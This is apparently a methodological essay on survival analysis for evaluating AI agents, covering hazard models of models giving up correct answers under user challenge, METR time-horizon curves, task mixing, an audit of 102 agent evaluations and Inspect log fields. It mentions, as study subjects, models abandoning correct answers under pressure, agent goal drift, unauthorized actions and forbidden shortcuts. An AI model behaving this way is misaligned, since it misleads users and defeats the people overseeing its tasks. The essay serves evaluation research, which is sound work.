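*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses time-varying covariates in a Cox model of agents that search the web. The event is the agent's first correct answer, and the covariates record three ways in which test material can leak into the search results. Each covariate switches from 0 to 1 at the turn when that leak happens. If the model instead compared runs that ever had a leak with runs that never did, it would treat the eleven turns before a leak at turn 12 as turns with a leak, which would bias the estimate toward leaks slowing the agent down.

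Even when a covariate is timed correctly, it may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. An agent that is losing track of its goal may start writing longer messages, and context length would then predict drift without causing it. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) addresses a similar problem in 13,842 people by predicting disease in each interval from a health score measured in the previous 90-day window. Lagging the covariate by a few steps would do the same for agents, though it cannot remove the effect of a cause that acts on both context length and drift over a longer time.

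The group of runs still at risk also changes over time. Bogdanov and colleagues plotted the average share of other agents that each remaining agent had seen give in. The number an agent has seen give in can only rise, but the average sometimes fell because agents that had seen many others give in were more likely to give in themselves and drop out of the average.

### Nine models under challenge

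Li and colleagues focused on changing covariates in their study of 36,951 conversation turns from nine models. Each conversation starts with a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly. The model then receives up to eight messages challenging its answer, and the event is its first wrong answer. The questions and messages come from the benchmark in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). The messages are fixed templates, ranging from "Are you sure?" to claims of expertise and suggestions of a particular wrong answer.

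The main covariates describe how much the user's messages change, so "drift" in this study refers to the user's wording and not to the model's behavior. Software converts each message into a list of numbers, e_t, that represents its meaning. The change at turn t is

D(t) = 1 − cos(e_{t−1}, e_t),

which is 0 for two identical messages and about 1 for unrelated ones. The accumulated change C(t) is the sum of all the changes up to turn t. A further covariate compares each message with the average of all the earlier ones.

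In a Cox model, an abrupt change raised the hazard of a wrong answer, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Accumulated change lowered the hazard, with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues conclude that sudden shifts are dangerous and gradual ones are protective.

They also compared how well several kinds of regression predict failure in conversations not used for fitting. They measured this by concordance, the share of pairs of conversations that a regression puts in the right order of survival, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were good and close together, at 0.874 for two accelerated failure time models, 0.861 for a Cox model, and 0.845 for a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees.

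The failure time models seem to have a much larger advantage in the accuracy of their probabilities. Li and colleagues measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Averaged over the eight turns, it is about 0.18 for the failure time models and 0.34 for the Cox models. But always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The Cox models do worse than that from turn 3 on, so something probably went wrong with their predicted probabilities. At turns 3 to 5, the failure time models score between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as always predicting 50%.

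Their advantage comes mostly from the last turns. The log-normal model scores 0.116 at turn 7 and 0.000 at turn 8, which is hard to believe because a score of zero requires predictions that are both certain and right for every conversation. The zero looks like a product of how the scoring treats the end of the conversation. Without turn 8, the log-normal model's average rises from 0.18 to 0.21.

Li and colleagues chose these models partly because tests rejected proportional hazards for abrupt change (p = 0.03 in the simpler Cox model), but the Weibull model they prefer also has proportional hazards. They also take this rejection to mean that the risk of failure accelerates during a conversation. The test only checks whether a covariate's effect changes over time, and a Cox model allows the baseline risk to rise or fall freely.

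The most practical result is an alert system from Li and colleagues, who report that a simple failure time model can flag most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alerts. However, if the model associates high accumulated change with long survival, it might flag conversations early simply because accumulated change is always low at first. Comparing the model with a rule that flags every conversation at a fixed turn would show how much the covariates add.

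### Does accumulated change protect?

The sum C(t) can only grow, so a conversation that lasts longer accumulates more change. Suppose that every new message adds 0.5 and that change has no effect on the model. A conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total of 0.5, and one that fails at turn 8 has 3.5. Fitting a failure time model to these totals would associate three extra units of change with a fourfold increase in survival time, or about 59% more time per unit, entirely because of immortal time.

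Li and colleagues' failure time models are open to this problem because they summarize each whole conversation in a single set of covariates. These models' agreement with the Cox model is therefore weak support for a protective effect. The concordance of 0.874 is also in doubt, since a summary of a finished conversation can reveal how long it lasted. In an appendix, Li and colleagues treat the Cox hazard ratios as descriptive and base their main conclusions on the other models, but the Cox model would be safer for accumulated change.

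The evidence for a real effect is stronger there. The Cox model updates the covariates at every turn and compares each failing conversation only with others that have reached the same turn. In the example with 0.5 per message, all conversations at the same turn would have the same total, and the Cox model would show no effect. The growth of the sum therefore cannot by itself produce the hazard ratios below 1, which appear in every model shown. The test of proportional hazards found no clear evidence that the effect changes over time. Li and colleagues suggest that a language model that has come through several shifts adapts to the changing conversation, although they also mention that the challenges may become less effective.

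The Cox result has at least two other explanations. One is that the conversations that survive a lot of change may have easy questions, on which the model was never likely to fail. Li and colleagues adjust for difficulty level and subject, and their simpler Cox model includes a random term for each conversation's unmeasured fragility. But each conversation fails at most once, so the data provide little information about that fragility without further assumptions.

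The other explanation is the benchmark's design. In the version of *Firm or Fickle?* with varied messages, each of the eight messages appears once, in random order, so once a conversation has used the most distinctive ones, only the others remain. If the distinctive messages are also the most persuasive, high accumulated change will predict a lower hazard simply because the hardest challenges are over. Li and colleagues do not list message type among their covariates, so their regression cannot separate the two explanations.

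There is also a difficulty in reading the two coefficients separately, because the latest change is part of the accumulated total. If β₁ belongs to abrupt change and β₂ to accumulated change, then

β₁ × D(t) + β₂ × C(t) = (β₁ + β₂) × D(t) + β₂ × C(t − 1).

The effect of one more unit of change at the current turn is therefore the product of the two hazard ratios. For Gemini, this is at most about 1.2 × 0.8, or slightly below 1. For GPT-4o, it is between about 0.9 and 3.7. The full effect could be larger, because a sudden shift also tends to increase the distance from the earlier messages, which raises the hazard in this model. But the published ratios for abrupt change alone overstate the danger of an abrupt message. Using C(t − 1) as the covariate would avoid the overlap.

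One passage in the paper contradicts the protective effect. It describes conversations in the top quarter of accumulated change as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with more than 7.8 for low-risk ones. The table beside it gives different survival times for each regression, which suggests that the groups were formed from predicted risk and that the description is a mistake. If the description is correct, the paper has evidence both that accumulated change delays failure and that it hastens it.

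The random order of the messages would allow a much better test. Because the templates are fixed, an analyst can calculate before a conversation starts how much change its first four messages will contain, whether or not the model survives that long. The analyst could then compare survival from the first turn between conversations that have the same four messages in different orders, and therefore different amounts of change. This comparison would involve no immortal time, and any difference beyond chance would be an effect of the order. Survival might also depend on whether the most persuasive message came early or late, so the comparison should hold that message's position fixed.

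## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a run goes on?

An agent that has worked well for 50 steps deserves more trust at step 51 if its hazard falls during a run, and less if it rises. Most of the published debate relies on data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. These data measure success at software tasks, so the hazard here covers every kind of failure, including drift.

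### A constant hazard

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. An agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. This would happen if a long task were a chain of equally risky parts and the agent could not recover from a mistake in any of them. With T₅₀ as the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t would be

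S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a run, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with an eight-hour horizon, meaning that it completes half of eight-hour tasks, would complete a quarter of 16-hour tasks, even if each consisted of two ordinary days of work.

The horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5. For 80%, this gives 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. Exponential curves also fit METR's charts for six agents about as well overall as METR's own curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one. This comparison was informal, and Ord called for a proper statistical test.

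People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. It was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

### A falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, its survival function is

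S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k).

The hazard is constant if the shape parameter k is 1, rises if k is greater than 1 and falls if k is less than 1. With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter every time the elapsed time doubles.

Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant hazard, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since the Weibull includes the constant hazard as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

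The shape matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. Here is what three values of k imply for an agent with a ten-hour horizon:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |

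An agent with a lower k does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. The 99% horizons are extrapolations. The shortest tasks in METR's suite take a person about a second, so none is short enough to test the 0.4-second figure.

METR itself fits a log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

The hazard implied by METR's standard curve falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and otherwise rises before it falls. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures correspond to a β of about 0.6, so the curve also implies a falling hazard for this model, although METR did not choose it for that reason.

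Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Ord points out that they differ at high reliability, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". The different formulas explain only part of that gap. If both curves had a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, their 99% horizons would be 31 seconds for the Weibull and 69 seconds for the log-logistic. The fitted curves must therefore already differ noticeably at lower success rates.

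### Later fits and newer data

METR tested about a dozen curves on how well they predicted each model's performance on families of similar tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and the standard log-logistic curve did about equally well. A log-logistic curve with the same β for every model did best.

A shared β means that one agent's curve is a stretched copy of another's. This agrees with Ord's observation that k hardly changed as models improved, while the overall level of the hazard fell. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) states that if the horizons for all success rates grow by the same factor, the hazard must have fallen by that factor at every point in the task. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon doubled in 212 days and the 80% horizon in 213.

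The estimated shape, β, is sensitive to a few surprising failures. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, which raises β from about 0.6 to about 0.9. Much of the apparent fall in this model's hazard therefore comes from occasional failures on tasks that should have been easy for it.

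*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, letting difficulty follow a flexible curve in human time. Its estimates predicted success on unseen task families better than METR's shared-slope curve on all twelve measures. Estimated difficulty rose steadily with human time below 2 minutes and above 30 minutes, but was nearly flat in between. A constant hazard per human minute cannot produce that pattern, because an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would then complete only 46% of 30-minute ones (0.95 to the power 15 is 0.46). A Weibull curve with a single k cannot produce it either, because its hazard can't fall and then rise again.

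The longest tasks in that suite take people about 30 hours, and few come close to that length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) gives newer measurements. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer tasks, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

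The shape parameter k also affects forecasts. At that rate, if the hazard keeps shrinking by the same factor at every point in a run, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon when k = 1, and about 37 months after when k = 0.6.

### Why success rates do not show the hazard within a run

A Kaplan-Meier curve follows runs from step to step, whereas METR records only whether each run succeeded and compares runs on tasks of different lengths. Suppose an agent completes 84% of one-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6, which means the hazard falls over time, fits both figures. But the hazard could also be constant within each run, with a 16% chance of failure per hour on one-hour tasks and 7% per hour on ten-hour tasks. The pass-or-fail record also doesn't show when a run went wrong, such as whether the agent misread the instructions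 in the first minute or broke a working program in the last.

The time scale is a further obstacle because it measures how long tasks take people. METR stresses that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently (*Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, 2026). Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. If two tasks each take a person ten hours, the same agent could need 100 steps for one and 1,000 for the other, so converting a hazard per human hour into a hazard per step requires the agent's logs.

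The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. When it announced the 228-task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. An error that multiplied every time by the same factor would stretch the curve without changing its shape. Random errors flatten the curve because they put some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa, which makes k look smaller.

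METR tried to correct for the random errors by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating backwards. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the Weibull curve's 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes, which implies that k rises from about 0.50 to 0.66. Noise could therefore explain part of the apparent fall in the hazard, though METR considers the correction very uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

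Task length is also confounded with difficulty. Ten-hour tasks usually involve different work from one-hour tasks. They may require skills that no one-hour task requires, or they may be long only because they involve a lot of routine typing. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that, in this range, the kind of task matters much more than its length.

METR's success rates pool every kind of failure, including wrong answers, crashes and abandoned goals. Suppose the hazard of breakdown falls from 0.020 to 0.005 per step during a run, while the hazard of drift rises from 0.002 to 0.010. The total hazard falls from 0.022 to 0.015, so the agent seems to become safer even though its hazard of drift has risen fivefold.

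### How mixing makes a hazard fall

The hazard measured at each step across all runs can fall even if no run becomes safer. Suppose 500 runs are on easy tasks, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per step, and another 500 are on hard tasks, with a constant hazard of 0.10 per step.

| Steps completed | Easy runs left | Hard runs left | Pooled hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.055 |
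| 10 | 452 | 174 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 409 | 61 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 303 | 3 | 0.011 |

The pooled hazard drops by four-fifths in 50 steps because the hard runs fail first and leave the risk set. Survival in this mixture falls to 80% after about 4 steps and to 50% after about 17. The ratio of these two times is about a quarter, the same as the ratio of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, and it would give a Weibull shape k of about 0.8. We would therefore expect a k below 1 if every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were riskier per minute than others. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, before changing his view. The low k for people may have a similar explanation, since their curve combines people of different ability.

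Mixing runs with different hazards can even hide a hazard that rises in every run. If both hazards in the example double after step 20, to 0.02 and 0.20, the pooled hazard at step 21 is 0.043. This is lower than the 0.055 at the start, even though each remaining run is now twice as likely to fail at its next step as it was at the start.

Mixing runs with constant or falling hazards cannot produce a rising pooled hazard, as long as the reasons for censoring are unrelated to the risk of failure. A rise in the pooled hazard is therefore good evidence that some runs become riskier as they go on. The late rise that Bogdanov and colleagues describe for Llama 3.1 8B cannot come from mixing alone, and neither can the rising chance of a right answer in Jiang and colleagues' mathematics data.

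The reason the pooled hazard falls may not matter for predicting when a run will fail. An operator who draws runs from the same mixture can expect a hazard of about 0.011 after 50 steps under either explanation. But the reason does matter for deciding whether to restart a run at step 50 to clear its context. If the hazard is low because the surviving tasks are easy, it will probably stay near 0.011 after the restart. If it is low because the agent has become more reliable during the run, the restart could raise it back to 0.055. Dividing a long task among several fresh agents would carry the same risk.

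### Telling mixing from real change

**Repeated runs of the same task** show how much tasks differ. In the example mixture, 37% of all runs fail within ten steps. A second run of the same task fails within ten steps 58% of the time if the first one did, and 25% of the time if it did not. If tasks did not differ, both figures would be 37%.

METR's agents attempt each task several times, and the results vary a great deal from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result. If success depended only on how long the task takes a human and the runs were independent, this should have happened about 60% of the time, but it happened 83% of the time.

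This is strong evidence of mixing in METR's data. It shows that tasks of similar length have very different chances of success, so the hazard averaged over tasks should appear to fall even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. It does not rule out a real fall as well, because pass-or-fail results don't record when the unsuccessful runs failed.

**Random effects** let an analyst estimate the hazard while allowing for such differences. In a table with one row per run per step, the regression for run i of task j becomes

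log(h_ij(t)/(1 − h_ij(t))) = α_t + u_j,

where u_j is the unmeasured riskiness of the task, usually drawn from a normal distribution. If the α_t still fall with t after the analyst includes u_j, the hazard falls within tasks and not only in the pool. The model needs several runs per task, because a single run reveals little about u_j.

Nguyen and Fithian use the same idea for success rates. In their model, a task's difficulty is the sum of a curve in human time, a random term for its family of similar tasks and a random term for the task itself. Another parameter allows for correlation among one AI's repeated runs of a task. An analyst could test whether the hazard changes within tasks by combining these terms with a record of the step at which each run failed.

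Runs of the same task can also differ, for example in how good their starting plan is, and those with poor plans will tend to fail first. A random effect for the task cannot capture these differences.

Resuming a run from saved states can show whether its hazard falls as it goes on. Suppose an evaluator saves a run at steps 10 and 40, continues it 100 times from each point, and counts how many continuations fail within ten steps. The task and the early plan are the same in both sets. If the hazard is a constant 0.01 per step, about 10% will fail from either point. If it was 0.04 around step 10 and had fallen to 0.01 by step 40, about a third will fail from step 10 and about 10% from step 40. Repeating this for many runs would show whether the hazard typically falls.

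The saved state has to include the files, the agent's context and anything else the agent has changed, or the continuation will be a different run. Raghu and colleagues resumed runs that had hit their budget, so the method is practical at least for question answering. But only runs that last 40 steps can supply a state from step 40. If some runs get into trouble at step 25 and fail soon afterwards, states saved later will come mostly from runs that avoided that trouble. Saving states only a few steps apart reduces this problem, because fewer runs fail between one saved state and the next.

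## What must an evaluation record for the analysis to be possible?

Every estimate so far has used three facts about each run: how many steps it lasted, how it ended, and what limit it was under. Jiang and colleagues recorded the length, correctness and cut-off of each mathematics answer separately, so they could use a single fitted model to predict success at any token budget up to their limit. A pass rate alone would have given them the success rate at only one budget. Published evaluations of agents rarely provide all three.

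### An audit of 102 evaluations

Bouke searched for multi-step agent evaluations, dated between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026, that measured unauthorized actions, stopping on impossible tasks, forbidden shortcuts, budget exhaustion or persistence. The search covered preprints, conference proceedings, and publications by developers and safety institutes. Bouke also followed citations in both directions, and stopped when two rounds of queries in a row found nothing new. Of the 102 evaluations found, Bouke read 67 in full, 29 in part or through another source, and 6 only as abstracts.

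Bouke answered the same questions about each evaluation, and a script turned the answers into verdicts on what an analyst could estimate. These are the main counts:

| Did the evaluation... | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budget exhaustion from failure? | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
| Tell the agent its budget? | 5 | 2 | 3 | 92 |
| Record a deliberate stop as a separate outcome? | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
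| Release step-level data? | 20 | 6 | 33 | 43 |

Of the 102 evaluations with a budget, 79 did not distinguish agents that failed from agents that were still working when the budget ran out, so nobody can reconstruct the risk set from their results. Ninety of the 102 did not report whether the agent knew its budget (the table's 92 includes two evaluations without a budget), so readers can't judge whether the results would hold for a different budget.

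The evaluations also used 17 units of attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. In 53 evaluations, the budget could not serve as a time scale because the evaluation counted only whole runs or tasks, or stated no budget in its own unit.

Only 26 evaluations released step-level data in full or in part, and none met every condition of Bouke's model. The closest was an 840-run study of reasoning effort. It counted turns, separated budget exhaustion from failure and used fixed budgets of 20 and 32 turns, but it did not record deliberate stops as an outcome.

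The exact counts are uncertain because many of the answers were hard to code. A second coder, who did not see the first set of answers, coded a sample of 30 evaluations. The two coders agreed in only 50% of cases on the unit of attempt, and equally often on the detailed answer about releasing step-level data. They agreed in 87% of cases on whether the evaluation recorded deliberate stops at all. For yes-or-no versions of the questions about exhaustion, step-level data and blocked attempts, agreement was between 73% and 77%. Those percentages are inflated because two coders who both usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.31 and 0.47 for these questions.

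Bouke then tightened the definitions and recoded 50 evaluations, including all 26 with step-level data. This changed 108 of the first coder's 550 answers, about a fifth. The other 52 evaluations were not recoded.

Other readings of the unclear answers change the counts but not the overall picture. The number of evaluations that merge exhaustion with failure could be as high as 90 instead of 79, and the number that record deliberate stops as a separate outcome could be 38 instead of 26. The number that release step-level data falls to 20 if partial releases don't count, but it could also be well above 26, since Bouke could not determine the answer for 43 evaluations.

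Bouke acknowledges that the audit questions favor what his own model needs. A study of drift needs less. Two of the 26 evaluations with step-level data also separated exhaustion from failure and had a budget usable as a time scale, which is enough for a simple survival curve if the data include the event of interest. The audit counted an evaluation as a "no" if it didn't mention exhaustion, so some of the 79 evaluations may have the distinction between exhaustion and failure in their logs without having published it.

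In the goal drift study by Menon and colleagues, one of the 26, Bouke classed the unit of attempt as "other" and the budget, between 10 and 45, as unusable for measuring time at risk. He also found that the study did not separate budget exhaustion from failure or report whether the agents knew their budget. His view of the budget seems too strict for a drift analysis. Every step has its own drift score, so an analyst could get drift times by applying a threshold, but would still need to know whether any runs had broken down.

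### The record for each run and each step

Bouke proposes a standard record with one row per attempt. It includes the agent's budget, whether the agent knew that budget, what happened on that attempt, and whether a monitor intervened. A study of drift should add a drift score and the number of tokens used.

Much of this record already exists in the logs of Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Inspect calls a run a "sample", a repeat of the same task an "epoch", and a single call to the model a "turn". The table compares what an analyst needs for each run with the fields listed in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*:

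| Needed for each run | Purpose | Field in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Linking the run to its steps | `uuid` |
| Task and repeat number | Resampling whole tasks | `id`, `epoch` |
| Seed of the simulated environment | Giving two agents the same conditions | None; add to `metadata` |
| Model, task settings and software versions | Comparing conditions | `model`, `task_args`, `packages` |
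| Steps completed | Measuring time at risk | `turn_count` |
| Tokens used | Measuring time in tokens | `model_usage`, `token_limit_usage` |
| Budget | Identifying cut-offs | `turn_limit`, `token_limit`, `message_limit`, `time_limit` |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | Judging whether results apply to other budgets | None; add to `metadata` |
| Who or what stopped the run | Separating cut-offs from other stops | `limit`, `error` |
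| Type of ending and drift time | Estimating each kind of failure | None; the analyst must derive them |

For each step, an analyst needs the run identifier, the step number, the tokens used, the action and its result, and the drift score. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* has event types for model calls, tool calls, errors, limits and scores. Scores can be marked as "intermediate", so an evaluator could use them to store a drift score after each step.

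UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn these logs into tables. `samples_df()` produces one row per run, and `events_df()` one row per event. Keeping only the agent's own model calls gives one row per step, the format that hazard regression requires. The analyst should check that the number of rows for each run matches its `turn_count`, because monitors and graders can also call models.

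### What the default scores hide

A run that hits a limit in Inspect ends without an error and still receives a score. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, such a run is "nearly always" scored as incorrect. If an evaluation publishes only its accuracy, readers therefore can't distinguish runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed, even though the log's `limit` field records the difference.

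Crashes can have the opposite effect and disappear from the accuracy figure. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error, and one unreadable verdict from the grader model. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it counts only the first two runs. If the third run had crashed during the task, and the evaluator had chosen to score crashed runs, it could have counted as wrong and lowered the accuracy to 33%. An analyst couldn't determine from either figure how many runs broke down.

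When a model judges drift step by step and one of its verdicts is unreadable, the drift score for that step is missing. Counting the step as free of drift would make the agent look more faithful than the evidence supports. Inspect can label such cases `grader_failed`, which distinguishes them from a refusal or malformed output by the agent.

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error. The runs that have finished by then tend to be short, so analyzing only those would distort the curve. The evaluator can set `fail_on_error=False` to let the other runs continue.

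Inspect can also retry a crashed run automatically. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that this can shift the results if certain inputs trigger a bug in the agent, because those inputs get extra chances to succeed. In a survival analysis the crash is also a result, but for each failed attempt the log saves only the error and the events since the last model call before it, so an analyst may be unable to tell how many steps the attempt lasted. It is safer to leave retries off and decide afterwards whether each crash was a breakdown or an infrastructure fault.

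The `limit` field can also record endings other than a run reaching a budget fixed in advance. The documented reasons include a request to end the run from a tool call approver, which can be a person or a model, and there is also an "operator" type. Treating all these endings as administrative censoring could make the agent look safer than it is, as in the earlier example of a monitor that stopped suspicious runs. A run that hung can also appear in a recovered log as stopped by the operator, although it may have been a breakdown.

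Even a true budget may allow different numbers of steps in different runs. Inspect's message limit counts every message in the conversation, and one turn often produces several. If the limit is 30 messages and the prompt takes up two, an agent that makes one tool call per turn gets 14 turns, because each turn adds two messages. An agent that makes three tool calls per turn adds four messages each time and gets seven turns.

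Token limits can vary even more. By default, they count both the text the model reads and the text it writes, and the model usually rereads the conversation at every turn. A limit of 500,000 tokens lasts about 31 turns if each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, but only about 22 if each adds 2,000. A turn limit avoids both problems when the analysis measures time in steps.

Evaluators can change some limits while a run is in progress, and Inspect logs who made each change, when and why. An analyst should check these entries, because extending the budget only for runs that seem to be going well would make the censoring informative. Software updates can also change when a run ends. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that since version 0.3.277, Inspect blocks a new model call once a run has reached its token limit exactly, so the same budget may end some runs one turn earlier than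 before.

### The analysis in order

The evaluator should make the first three decisions before seeing any results, because each of them can change which agent looks better.

1. Write down the event rule, including the drift score, the threshold and the number of steps for which it must persist. State how refusals and missing scores count, and where the clock starts.
2. Choose the unit of time, the budget, and an end point for the restricted mean that is no later than the budget. Decide whether to tell the agent its budget.
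3. List the possible endings and decide which are competing events and which are censoring. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends describing the expected impact of competing events first and justifying which ones the analysis includes.
4. Make a few trial runs and check that the log contains every field in the record. If the trial leads to a change in the event rule, leave these runs out of the results.
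5. Carry out the planned runs and keep every one in the data, including those that crashed.
6. Classify the endings without looking at which model or prompt produced them. Have a second person classify a sample, and report how often the two agree.
7. Build one table of runs and one of steps. Each run should have exactly one ending and one row for every step at which it was at risk. For the ten fund-manager runs, the second table should have 560 rows.
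8. Calculate the Kaplan-Meier curve for all failures together, the Aalen-Johansen estimate for each type of failure, and the restricted mean. If there are several runs per task, resample whole tasks to get the intervals.
9. Compare agents by their restricted means and by their cause-specific hazards of drift and breakdown. Use regression if several conditions vary at once.
10. Repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser drift threshold, and with doubtful endings classified the other way. If a person or monitor stopped some runs, calculate the results as if all of them would have drifted and then as if none would have.

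A single alternative threshold may not be enough for the last step. The twelve-quarter run discussed earlier had drift times from 3 to 12 under nine reasonable rules. If the ranking of two agents depends on the rule, evaluators should report this.

### What a report should print

Medical guidance recommends reporting competing events as well as the event of interest. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* warns that focusing on one cause can hide features that affect how that cause is interpreted, and recommends plotting the cumulative incidence curves. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* recommends that when a trial combines several events into one outcome, researchers also analyze each event separately. For agents, "drift or breakdown" is a combined outcome of this kind.

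A short table can hold the main results. Here it is for the ten fund-manager runs:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs started | 10 |
| Endings by type | 4 drifts, 3 breakdowns, 2 at the step budget, 1 at the token cap |
| Runs at risk just before steps 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81 | 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 |
| Cumulative incidence of drift by step 100 | 44% (standard error about 17 percentage points) |
| Cumulative incidence of breakdown by step 100 | 32% |
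| Still working toward the goal after step 100 | 24% |
| Restricted mean time to any failure, up to step 100 | 59.2 steps (95% interval 39 to 79) |
| Drift by step 100 if a server fault caused run A's crash | 49% |

The text around the table should state the event rule, the budget and whether the agent knew it.

Bouke also asks evaluators to release step-level data or, at a minimum, the number of events of each type at each step. If those counts include cut-offs, other researchers can recalculate the Kaplan-Meier curve, the cumulative incidences and the restricted mean without the transcripts. They would also need to know which task each run belonged to in order to resample whole tasks, and the drift score at every step to test a different drift threshold.
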